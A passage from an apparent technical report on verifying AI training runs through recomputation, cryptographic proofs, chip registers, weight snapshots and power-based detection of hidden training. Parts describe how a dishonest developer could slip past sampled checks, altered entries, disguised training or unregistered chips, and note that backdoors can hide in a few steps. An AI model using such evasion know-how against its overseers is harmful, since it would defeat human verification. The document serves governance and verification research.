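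*Verde* applies this idea to machine learning. A client gives the same job to two or more companies and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, the referee settles the dispute. The client can be the referee, even with only a modest computer.

If the companies used pure bisection and each kept only the middle checkpoint, they would have to repeat half of the run to find the next midpoint, then a quarter, then an eighth, which adds up to almost the whole run. Arun and colleagues have them save and compare many checkpoints in each round instead. With 20 per round, the companies repeat 1/20 + 1/400 + ... of the run, or about 5%, and a run of 1.15 million steps needs five rounds. With 100 per round, they repeat only about 1%, but storing the weights of an 8-billion-weight model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

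Once the referee knows the step, each company sends it a list of hashes, one for every operation in an agreed order. The referee finds the first hash that differs and asks both companies for the details of that operation. There are three possibilities:

- The operations themselves differ. The referee looks up in the model's description which one is correct.
- The inputs differ. The referee checks where the input should have come from, which is either the opening checkpoint or an earlier operation on which both companies agreed.
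- The outputs differ. The referee repeats this one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The method requires exact repeatability, since an ordinary rounding difference would look like a false result. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of additions across different NVIDIA chips. It increased the training time of a Llama model with a billion weights by 67% on an A100 and by 374% on the older, smaller T4. The software works only in FP32 and only on one chip at a time, so it could not yet settle a dispute about a run like Meta's.

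At least one of the companies must also be honest, because if they all submit the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. Every company does the whole job, so the total computation at least doubles. For a frontier run, the method is better used only when a sampled segment fails to match. The referee would then see the inputs of a single operation and a list of hashes, which reveal far less than the whole segment would.

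### What a perfect match leaves open

If the verifier repeats all 10,000 segments and every one matches, it knows that the declared data and settings turn the starting weights into the finished ones.

The verifier still does not know where the starting weights came from, unless they are random and the specification contains their seed. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and both *OVIG* and Jin and colleagues take that model as given. That model might contain a backdoor, or its training might have used more computing than the rules allow. To rule these out, the verifier also needs transcripts of the run that produced the model and any earlier runs, back to random weights.

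A match also doesn't show that the data were acceptable. In the fine-tuning schemes, the client supplies the data and will notice if the company uses something else. But the developer of a frontier model chooses its own data, so it can commit to a data set containing forbidden material and train on it as declared, and every segment will match. Someone has to examine the data separately, for instance by running a classifier over them.

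Repeating the declared run also does not reveal what else the developer ran. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre first let the verifier confirm its declared jobs, partly by repeating some of them at a site that both sides trust, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. At 40% utilisation, the 8,192 chips in Meta's cluster that were not part of the Llama run could have performed about 2×10^25 FLOP in 70 days, twice the EU's threshold, without changing any of the Llama run's checkpoints.

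## Checking a run by cryptographic proof

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs the prover's weights and data, and enough chips to process them. If the prover instead does the extra work of producing a cryptographic proof, the verifier can check it on a laptop without seeing the weights or the data. This is possible because a weak computer can often check a strong computer's answer with far less work than the answer took to calculate.

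### Freivalds' test

Freivalds' test is a simple way to check a matrix multiplication. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C:

```
A = | 1  2 |      B = | 5  6 |      C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |          | 7  8 |          | 43  50 |
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and writes them as a column r. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result. Separately, it multiplies C by r:

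```
B × r        =  (5×1 + 6×2,    7×1 + 8×2)    =  (17, 23)
A × (B × r)  =  (1×17 + 2×23,  3×17 + 4×23)  =  (63, 143)
C × r        =  (19×1 + 22×2,  43×1 + 50×2)  =  (63, 143)
```

The last two lines match, so C passes. If the prover had changed the 22 to 23, the last line would begin with 65 and the test would fail. But a prover who knew r in advance could cheat, for example by changing the top row of C to 21 and 21, which still gives 63. The verifier must therefore choose r after the prover has committed to C. If each random number can take p different values, a false C passes with probability at most 1/p. In the number system that Peigné and colleagues use for their proofs, p is about two billion.

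For matrices this small, the test takes more work than multiplying again (12 multiplications instead of 8), but for large matrices it takes far less. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, while the test takes about 6n². When n is 16,384, the width of Llama's layers, the test takes about 1/5,500 as much work.

The random numbers are essential. If each were 1, the test would compare only the sum of each row of C, and a cheater could defeat it by adding 1 to one entry and subtracting 1 from another in the same row. The earlier check for faulty chips has the same weakness, with columns instead of rows, but it is good enough to catch accidental errors.

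### Interactive, succinct and zero-knowledge proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a prover and a verifier exchange messages, and the verifier sends random challenges that the prover cannot predict. The exchange must be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and *sound*, meaning that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Cryptographers use the term *arguments* for systems that are sound only against provers with limited computing power, as many practical systems are (Liao, Wang and colleagues, *zkLoRA*, 2025).

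The *sumcheck protocol*, which most proofs for AI models use, shows how such an exchange works. Suppose the prover claims that the four values of f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, with x and y each set to 0 or 1, add up to 10.

1. The prover adds up the values over y only, which leaves 3 + 4x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The expression gives 23, so the prover now has to justify 23.
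3. With x fixed at 5, the prover reports that f is 11 + y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 11 and 12, and confirms the total of 23.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, which gives 18. It checks that f(5, 7) really is 18.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different straight line in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier happens to pick that point, the prover has to lie again in the next round. The last false claim then contradicts the true value of f. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 16,384 products, such as an entry in one of Llama's matrix products, needs 14 rounds.

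The verifier needs only one value of f, at the end, which the prover can supply by opening a commitment. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, the prover uses a *lookup*, which shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes commitments, sumcheck and lookups as the main building blocks of proofs for neural networks.

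A proof is *succinct* if its size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation it covers. The prover can produce a proof without exchanging messages with the verifier by deriving each challenge from a hash of its earlier messages. This works because the prover cannot predict the hash before it has fixed those messages.

A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Formally, a program that doesn't know the secrets must be able to produce messages that nobody can efficiently tell apart from the real ones, which means the real messages cannot reveal the secrets.

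### What researchers have proved for AI models

Proofs of training began with very simple models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved the training of a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no predictions. The prover first spent close to an hour on a phase that depended on the data, then just under ten minutes on the exchange with the verifier.

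Proofs of *inference*, which show that a particular model produced a particular answer, have reached much larger models. The system in *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) handles models with up to 13 billion weights. According to Xia and colleagues, it takes 803 seconds on one 40-gigabyte A100 to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, in a test on a model with 7 billion weights, the same system took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. A lighter method in that paper takes milliseconds, but it relies on assumptions about how neural networks behave, which are weaker grounds for trust than the usual cryptographic assumptions.

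Speeds have improved since zkLLM. Xia and colleagues list a company's claim that it can prove 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, on one H100. That would be about 20 times zkLLM's speed per token, on a model more than twice as large. The claim comes from the company's blog and has not been peer-reviewed.

Fine-tuning is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight update. Liao and colleagues did this for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. Their system, now called VeriLoRA, took 122 seconds to prove one step for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, using an 80-gigabyte A100 and a batch of only one example. Computing the commitments took a further 156 to 554 seconds, while verification took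 less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so it is hard to tell how much of an advance this is.

The largest networks fully trained in these experiments, with every weight changing, are tiny by current standards. *zkDL* (2023) proves each update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights in less than a second, using batches of 64 examples. But the developers' page at the University of Waterloo, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives a time of one minute per update for a network of that size.

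*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that took 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights and batches of 16. Each new proof also confirms the previous one, so the final proof covers the whole run. It is 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds however many steps the run had. But proving time still grows with the number of steps. At 15 minutes each, proving the 1.15 million steps of Meta's run would take 33 years, even for a model 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

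Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that any method that proves each iteration has this problem, and they look for a way to avoid it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also try to avoid it in *zkLLMPoT*, by proving something about the finished model instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate benchmarks for each operation, so a complete proof would probably take longer.

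| System | What the proof covers | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One forward pass, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step, one example | 13 billion | 249 seconds on one A100, plus commitments |
| zkDL | One full training step | 10 million | From under a second to a minute |
| Kaizen | One full training step, linked to all earlier ones | 10 million | 15 minutes |
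| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one A100, main operations only |

A proof of a model's score could help enforce a rule that limits models' capabilities. It does not show how much computation went into training the model or which data the developer used, so it cannot replace a proof of the training run.

### Rounding and cost

Proof systems calculate in a *finite field*, typically whole numbers that start again from zero at a large prime, much as hours do at twelve. This arithmetic is exact, whereas AI chips round nearly every result. Developers of proof systems usually convert the model to whole numbers first, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. That may be good enough for a customer checking which model answered a question, but it is a serious problem for a verifier of a training run, because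 the proved weights would soon differ from the real ones.

Rounding also makes honest results fail Freivalds' test, because the two sides of the test add up the same products in different orders and so round differently. Peigné and colleagues considered converting the chip's numbers into whole numbers large enough to hold every digit. They estimate that each operation would then take about 121 times as much computation, and the exact product would still differ from the chip's rounded one. Cryptographers have begun to develop versions of sumcheck that allow small errors, but nobody has found a tolerance tight enough to distinguish rounding from cheating.

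Training in 8-bit whole numbers would avoid the problem, though Peigné and colleagues know of no frontier model pre-trained entirely this way. Rhyner and colleagues' exact 4-bit method might offer a similar advantage, because most of its sums need no rounding.

The second obstacle is the amount of computing a proof requires. A proof has to account for every intermediate number, and for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model these take up about 2.9 terabytes, according to Xia and colleagues. Each number also takes more space in the proof, often about 256 bits instead of 16. The prover has to commit to all this data and move it in and out of memory. The parts of an AI chip that multiply matrices quickly are of little use for this work, and most proof software doesn't use them.

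Peigné and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, so a proof would take about 15 trillion. That is almost 90 years of work for all the AI chips in the world, which Epoch AI estimates at 20 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for proofs may be too pessimistic, since VeriLoRA's ratio is only about 1,000. Even at that ratio, proving the Llama run would occupy all those chips for about two months.

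### The 2026 blueprint

Peigné and colleagues argue that this overhead comes from trying to prove everything in one piece. Their blueprint, published in June 2026, combines the commitments and network recordings described earlier with proofs of a random sample of the calculations.

When the auditor challenges a step, the prover loads the stored weights and repeats the step on ordinary chips. It then passes the results to a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The program inside does not repeat the step. It only checks the numbers that the prover supplies. For one entry in a matrix product, it works as follows:

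1. It confirms that the row of inputs and the column of weights belong to the Merkle trees from the original run.
2. It multiplies and adds these numbers in the declared order, with the same rounding as the chip.
3. It compares the result with the entry that the prover supplied, and confirms that this entry belongs to the committed output.
4. If the entry also travelled between servers, it confirms that the same number appears in the recorded traffic.

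Unlike the earlier systems, the program reproduces the chip's own arithmetic. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and checks the rounding with whole-number equations called *constraints*. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints. Functions of a single 16-bit number need only about 15, because a table can list all 65,536 possible inputs.

The public checking program works for any model because it reads the run specification as a secret input. But in most proofs of training, the public checking program reveals the training method, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes.

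Proving arithmetic with accurate rounding takes an enormous amount of computation. Peigné and colleagues assume that a chip can prove a million constraints per second, which covers about 11,000 multiplications and additions. In ordinary training, an H100 performs around 200 trillion per second. Proving every matrix product in one step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5.5×10^18 constraints, or more than 170 years on 1,024 chips. Sampling reduces this to 2.6×10^13 constraints, or about seven hours. The blueprint therefore becomes practical by leaving nearly all of the arithmetic unchecked, whereas VeriLoRA and Kaizen cover every operation in a step.

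The blueprint has three kinds of proof. The first is an *opening proof*, which links the commitment made before training to an actual training step. Once the prover publishes the commitment, the auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The prover runs one full training step on them from the committed starting weights, then proves that the examples belong to the data set and that the step followed the specification. The prover cannot prepare the answer in advance because it does not know which examples the auditor will pick. The proof establishes that the specification describes a working training step, but not that the prover used it for the rest of the run.

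*Step proofs* cover the later steps. The auditor picks a step, a set of numbers within it (such as one layer's output) and random entries in that set. The proofs are linked because each layer's committed output must be the next layer's input, and the weights after a step must follow from the weights and gradient before it. If the prover can no longer open an entry the auditor has picked, the auditor must count this as a failure and not draw another, because a cheater could otherwise claim to have lost entries that would expose the cheating.

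The auditor can choose how much to check at a time:

| Challenge | Proving time on 1,024 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers in a row, forward or backward | 11 minutes | About $360 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

These figures assume that the step processes 2,048 tokens, while Meta's largest batches had 16 million. Every token in the batch contributes to each entry of a weight's gradient, so checking these entries for a whole batch would take far more arithmetic. By the blueprint's formula, a full-step proof would need over 200 times as many constraints. The auditor could avoid this by also sampling which part of the batch to check, but that would give a cheater another way to escape detection.

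The third kind of proof enforces the limits that the prover announced before training. For a compute limit, each step proof carries a running total:

```
total FLOP after step t  =  total after step t−1  +  FLOP in step t
total FLOP after step t  ≤  declared maximum
```

This adds fewer than 100 constraints per step. The program calculates the FLOP in each step from the specification rather than measuring it, so the total is correct only if the run followed the specification. Peigné and colleagues therefore consider how a prover might do more work than it declares.

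A model with wider layers than declared would have weight matrices of the wrong shape, and a single opened weight could reveal this. A model with extra layers would produce gradients that don't fit the declared ones. A prover that trained on extra data would have to use examples outside the committed data set. If it used ten times the declared amount, 90% of its steps would contain such examples, and checking two random steps would catch it 99% of the time. For the same detection rate, the auditor needs seven checks if the prover used twice the declared amount, and 49 if it used an extra 10%. Extra steps would show up as extra traffic between servers, if someone builds the devices to record it.

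Peigné and colleagues estimate that all these checks would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. Compute limits are a good first target for the blueprint because hiding a large amount of computation changes many other things, which makes it easier to detect.

### What the samples can miss

By default, the auditor checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If the prover has altered 1% of the entries, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20. That is far lower than an auditor needs, but the chance rises quickly if the prover alters a smaller share of the entries.

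| Share of entries altered | Chance of detection with 4,605 entries | Entries needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically certain | 460 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 46,000 |

One of Llama's matrix products for 2,048 tokens has about 34 million entries, so even 0.01% is about 3,400 entries. A prover that alters that share of every product will still be caught soon, because checking one product has a 37% chance of detecting the change and checking ten has a 99% chance. A prover that alters only one product will probably escape.

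The blueprint protects attention less well. The chip never stores attention's intermediate results in its main memory, so the program has to recalculate much more to check each entry, and the blueprint therefore checks only 500 entries of attention's output. If the prover alters 1% of the entries, the auditor has about a 0.7% chance of missing them all, instead of 10^-20. If the prover alters 0.1%, that chance rises to 61%.

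These figures apply to a step that the auditor has picked. Picking steps follows the same formula as sampling segments for recomputation and has the same weakness. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing every false one is about 4 in 100,000. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the same number of checks has a 1% chance of including it. Peigné and colleagues accept this and describe the blueprint as "detection-grade". Proofs make the check more private and mean the auditor does not need to own a large cluster, but they do not make rare fraud easier to find.

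The low-priced plan also does not provide the strong guarantee. Peigné and colleagues suggest checking a mixture of 10,000 single operations, 500 layers, 100 six-layer blocks and ten full steps, which would cost $326,000, or about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. But if 1% of the steps are false, a sample of ten full steps has only a 10% chance of including a false one. The smaller checks improve on this mainly when a false step contains many wrong operations. Checking 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget.

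The plan that needs less computation may well be enough to check a rule on total compute. It is much less convincing as evidence that nobody planted a backdoor, since a small change to a few steps can plant one. Peigné and colleagues list finding the smallest change that would be useful to a cheater as an open problem.

### Measurements and estimates

Nobody has yet built the whole system. The slowdown from deterministic software was measured on a much smaller model than Llama 3.1 405B, and the proving times have only been calculated.

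| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic software | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured with 7 billion weights on eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% | Target for an optimised version; the current one adds 1.6 to 3.3% |
| Total slowdown of training | About 2 to 10% | Sum of the two figures above |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50 to 150 |
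| Proving speed per chip | 1 million constraints per second | Assumption, possibly optimistic |
| Proof of a full step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Calculated from the estimates above |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | 36 months | Forecast from June 2026 |

The total of 2 to 10% leaves out tensor parallelism, which Meta used and which is harder to make deterministic. If each multiplication and addition needs 150 constraints and chips prove them at half the assumed speed, the proofs will cost more than three times as much. The cheap plan would still be affordable, so uncertainty about cost is less worrying than whether the method works at all.

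The riskiest part is the proof of *backpropagation*, the calculation of gradients in the backward pass. Peigné and colleagues write that no one has demonstrated such a proof for a model with even a million weights, and that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. zkDL and Kaizen proved the training of networks ten times that size, but in whole-number arithmetic. The missing demonstration is for a language model in the chip's own floating-point arithmetic, with gradients that match the chip's bit for bit.

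The 36-month forecast, which would end in mid-2029, depends on solving this problem, on faster deterministic software for attention, and on a reliable way to match network traffic with the numbers in a training step. Peigné and colleagues make the forecast conditional on coordinated progress in all three areas, so it is best read as what might happen if the work goes well. They expect specialised verification chips to take six to ten years.

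A large enough quantum computer could probably forge VeriLoRA's proofs, because their commitments rely on elliptic curves. The older attestation signatures have the same long-term weakness. The blueprint's main proofs rely on hashes, which should stay secure for longer. Peigné and colleagues also consider wrapping them in a smaller elliptic-curve proof, but that proof would have the same weakness.

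The blueprint does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although Peigné and colleagues count two of these models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, as part of the current frontier. The router in such a model picks the experts during the run, so the specification cannot fix every operation in advance. The prover would have to commit to the router's choices at every step and prove that the chosen experts had the highest scores. The specification would also need a rule for breaking ties. The traffic between chips also depends on the routing, which makes it harder to match with the calculation.

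The blueprint also leaves out reinforcement learning for now. Peigné and colleagues started with the pre-training of dense models because it is the simplest case and later training builds on a pre-trained model. They also consider pre-training the largest single use of training compute. However, a developer could move the work that a rule was meant to limit to a later stage, where these proofs do not yet apply.

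## Looking for computing that was left out

A prover that trains two models and declares only one can pass every check described so far. The declared model's checkpoints match, its proofs are valid and its compute total is correct, while the prover trains the second model in another building. A prover can show that a run took place using only the records of that run, but to show that no other run took place, it has to account for everything its chips did, and the verifier has to know about all the chips.

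Baker and colleagues recommend accounting for chips rather than for electricity, data or code. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and code take up so little space that they are easy to hide. The verifier has to rule out both unreported work on the chips it knows about and the existence of any others. A prover could also split a forbidden run between known and unknown chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each at half the overall limit.

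### A register that starts at the factory

Shavit's 2023 framework combines a register of chips, firmware that takes snapshots of the weights, and inspections of randomly chosen chips. A group of governments starts the register by counting chips at the factories, for instance with cameras on the most important machines. Other companies then cut and package the chips, so the governments also follow each delivery. If chips go missing, the last holder is responsible. Each finished chip enters the register under its owner's name, and the owner reports any sale or damage. Inspections also test the register, because an owner who has secretly sold a chip cannot produce it for an inspector.

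Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading a run over many sites, none of which needs to be conspicuous, but all the chips still come from a few factories.

Chips sold before the register starts are harder to cover. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of them in 2023, many without the security features his scheme needs, and the number has grown enormously since. Any hidden run small enough to fit on these chips could go undetected. Cankaya's working draft leaves out chip tracking. A reader objected that a government and its companies could then build data centres without the verifier knowing. Cankaya agreed that the problem is very important, but expects the solution to be more political than technical.

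People may reveal computing missing from the register, because a hidden cluster of thousands of chips needs builders, technicians and engineers. Baker and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

### Snapshots of the weights

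To take a snapshot, the firmware in Shavit's scheme briefly freezes the chip, copies the weights to the prover's storage and keeps a hash of them. The timing has to be random, or the prover could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. When an inspector later asks for the training transcript that matches a snapshot from a forbidden run, the prover has to reveal the true transcript, forge one or refuse.

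Shavit assumes that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. In a run on 16,384 chips, this means that some chip takes a snapshot every 53 seconds. If the whole run had to wait one second each time, training would slow down by about 2%.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of the memory. Some chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish such work from training. He would therefore exempt some chips at first and press owners to enrol more over time. Until they do, the guarantee covers only the chips the prover agrees to have monitored.

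### How many chips to inspect

The verifier needs to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run. Shavit calculates how many it has to inspect:

```
s = ln(1 − p) / ln( 1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)) )  ×  Tm / T
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's examples |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | Result |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
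| H | Compute threshold, in FLOP | Depends on the rule |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform per day | 8.64×10^19 (an H100 at 10^15 per second) |
| T | Days the prover takes for the H FLOP beyond the threshold | One year in his table |
| C | Chips that the prover owns | 1,000 to 10 million |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

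The prover needs H / (a × T) chips to perform H FLOP in T days. Dividing this by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term with e, which is 95% with these values, is the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. Multiplying the two gives the chance that one inspection finds a snapshot from the run. The logarithms work as they did for sampling segments. The last factor lowers the number for long runs, because inspectors return several times while the run continues.

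One row of Shavit's table covers a run the size of Google's PaLM:

| Compute | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56×10^24 FLOP | 82 | 29 | about 2,980 | about 299,000 |

In each case, inspectors examine about 3% of the chips per year.

Larger runs are much easier to find. Suppose the threshold is 10^27 FLOP and the prover owns a million H100s. A run at the threshold would take 11.6 million chip-days, or about 386,000 chips for 30 days. A single inspection would then have a 37% chance of finding a snapshot from the run, and five would have a 90% chance. Five inspections every 30 days is about 61 a year, compared with about 7,600 a year for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

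The prover could use fewer chips for longer. If it spread the 10^27 FLOP over a year, it would need only 32,000 chips, and the verifier would need 75 inspections to keep the 90% chance of detection. With 61 inspections, the verifier would have an 85% chance. Shavit finds that stretching a run by up to 100 times lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, as long as the original run used no more than a fifth of the chips. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

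Faster chips increase the number of inspections needed, because a run uses fewer chips. If each chip were three times as fast, the number would rise from 61 to about 215. Training in 8-bit numbers has a similar effect, since it doubles an H100's peak rate. However, Shavit assumes that chips always run at their peak. At 40% utilisation, a 16-bit run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 96% of the million chips for a month, and almost any inspection would find it.

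The result also depends on the register being complete. A prover with another large cluster missing from the register could run everything there, and inspecting every registered chip would reveal nothing. Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Shavit would address this by treating all owners as one, which requires many more inspections. For a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP and ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

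The formula guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. A snapshot from before the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped training before crossing it. The 61 inspections give that chance of catching a run of 2×10^27 FLOP. To have the same chance of catching one that reaches 10^27, the verifier has to use 5×10^26 as the threshold in the formula, which raises the number of inspections to about 138. Shavit thinks smaller violations may matter less, since a model's error falls only slowly as compute increases.

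### Unexplained chip-hours

A verifier that knows about all the chips can also add up the chip-hours used by the declared jobs and see how many are left over. For large clusters, even a small remainder is a problem. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in a year. If the prover cannot account for 1% of those chip-hours, it could have used them for a training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

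Baker and colleagues would estimate the total amount of computing from sensors, such as power meters, and check a sample of the declared jobs by repeating them. But a prover might run a declared job efficiently, claim it took longer, and use the saved time for something else. The verifier therefore has to estimate how fast each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

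### Telling training from inference

A verifier can narrow down the possible uses of unexplained hours by measuring what the chips are physically doing. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication, and each step ends with an update of the weights. *Inference*, the use of a finished model to answer requests, does not update the weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still described finding robust indicators as a task for researchers. Several groups published measurements in 2026.

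For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of an H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier recognised training mainly by the weight update, and it worked on models that were new to it.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they alternated between disguising training and improving the classifier. The method is cheap because it needs no extra sensors, but the readings come from the prover's own machines, so the hardware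 has to prevent the prover from falsifying them.

Both classifiers learn from examples of training, including disguised training, and may miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. In tests on one H200 with a small language model, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds.

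Few verifiers will be able to put a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore looks for the rhythm of training, roughly one step per second, in a whole facility's electricity use. A meter that takes two readings per second would be enough. But the method was tested only on simulated data, in which one large job accounted for 90% of the AI chips' peak power. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also falsely trigger detection.

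| Study | What it measured | Undisguised training | Training in the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one chip | 97% accuracy overall | 48 to 88% detected; at least 98% with a second test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings of nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43 to 87% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current of one chip, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9% of windows detected |
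| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a facility | At least 96% of runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs within a day |

In small experiments, the most effective way to disguise training from the facility meter raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%. Kimpson did not test his detector against an operator who tailors the disguise to it, so his 99.9% figure may not hold against a determined state.

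Kimpson's method also depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. If the recordings leave out a legitimate activity, the monitor raises constant alarms and the verifier notices the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. The verifier can test the monitor by running some training of its own, but this does not reveal every such failure. The verifier therefore has to control what runs on the chips while it makes the recordings.

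False alarms are a serious problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, so checking a million chips once could produce 30,000 false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, which would mean about 1,900 an hour on 16,384 chips. Since a large run uses thousands of chips, the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise one together. But none of these studies measured more than eight real chips at once, so how well this would work is unclear. For now, classification seems more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving a violation.

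Restricting network traffic would set a firmer boundary. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. A group could still answer text requests, but it could not efficiently exchange gradients with other groups. A connection of one megabyte per second can carry about 250,000 tokens of text each second, but it would need more than nine days to send one full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B. A single group of 128 H100s could perform only about 1.6×10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. New training methods that exchange less data would weaken this limit.

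### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Most of the computing in a reinforcement-learning run can go into generating answers rather than learning from them. If the developer keeps one of every 10 to 30 answers, as Meta did in post-training, generation accounts for about 77 to 91% of the arithmetic and a larger share of the chip-hours.

In a reinforcement-learning run, the chips that generate answers may never update a weight, and may look just like chips that serve customers. A much smaller group of chips elsewhere can do the updates. A classifier that labels the time spent generating answers as inference is correct about what the chips are doing. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training only if it contains a complete update, so by his definition most of a reinforcement-learning run would not count as training. His recordings of training cover only fine-tuning on existing data,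 so his accuracy figures are little guide to how well a classifier would detect reinforcement learning.

Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules, partly because developers also improve results by giving finished models more computing time per answer. A verifier could instead check whether the generated text is used in later training. If it is, the chip-hours spent generating it belong to a training run, whatever the power meter shows. The verifier would need records of how the text was used, such as those in Dean and Larsen's compute-allocation reports, and a way to check them.

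### Filling and wiping memory

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere, and the memory that a declared job leaves free could hold it. Ten free gigabytes on each of 16,384 chips add up to 164 terabytes, enough for 40 copies of Llama's weights and optimiser state. The memory challenges that Baker outlined at the AViD workshop would fill this space with random data. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a related test, in which response times indicate whether data are in the chip's own fast memory or further away. The paper also describes timed calculations that a busy chip would finish late. These tests do not need trusted firmware, but they provide statistical evidence rather than proof.

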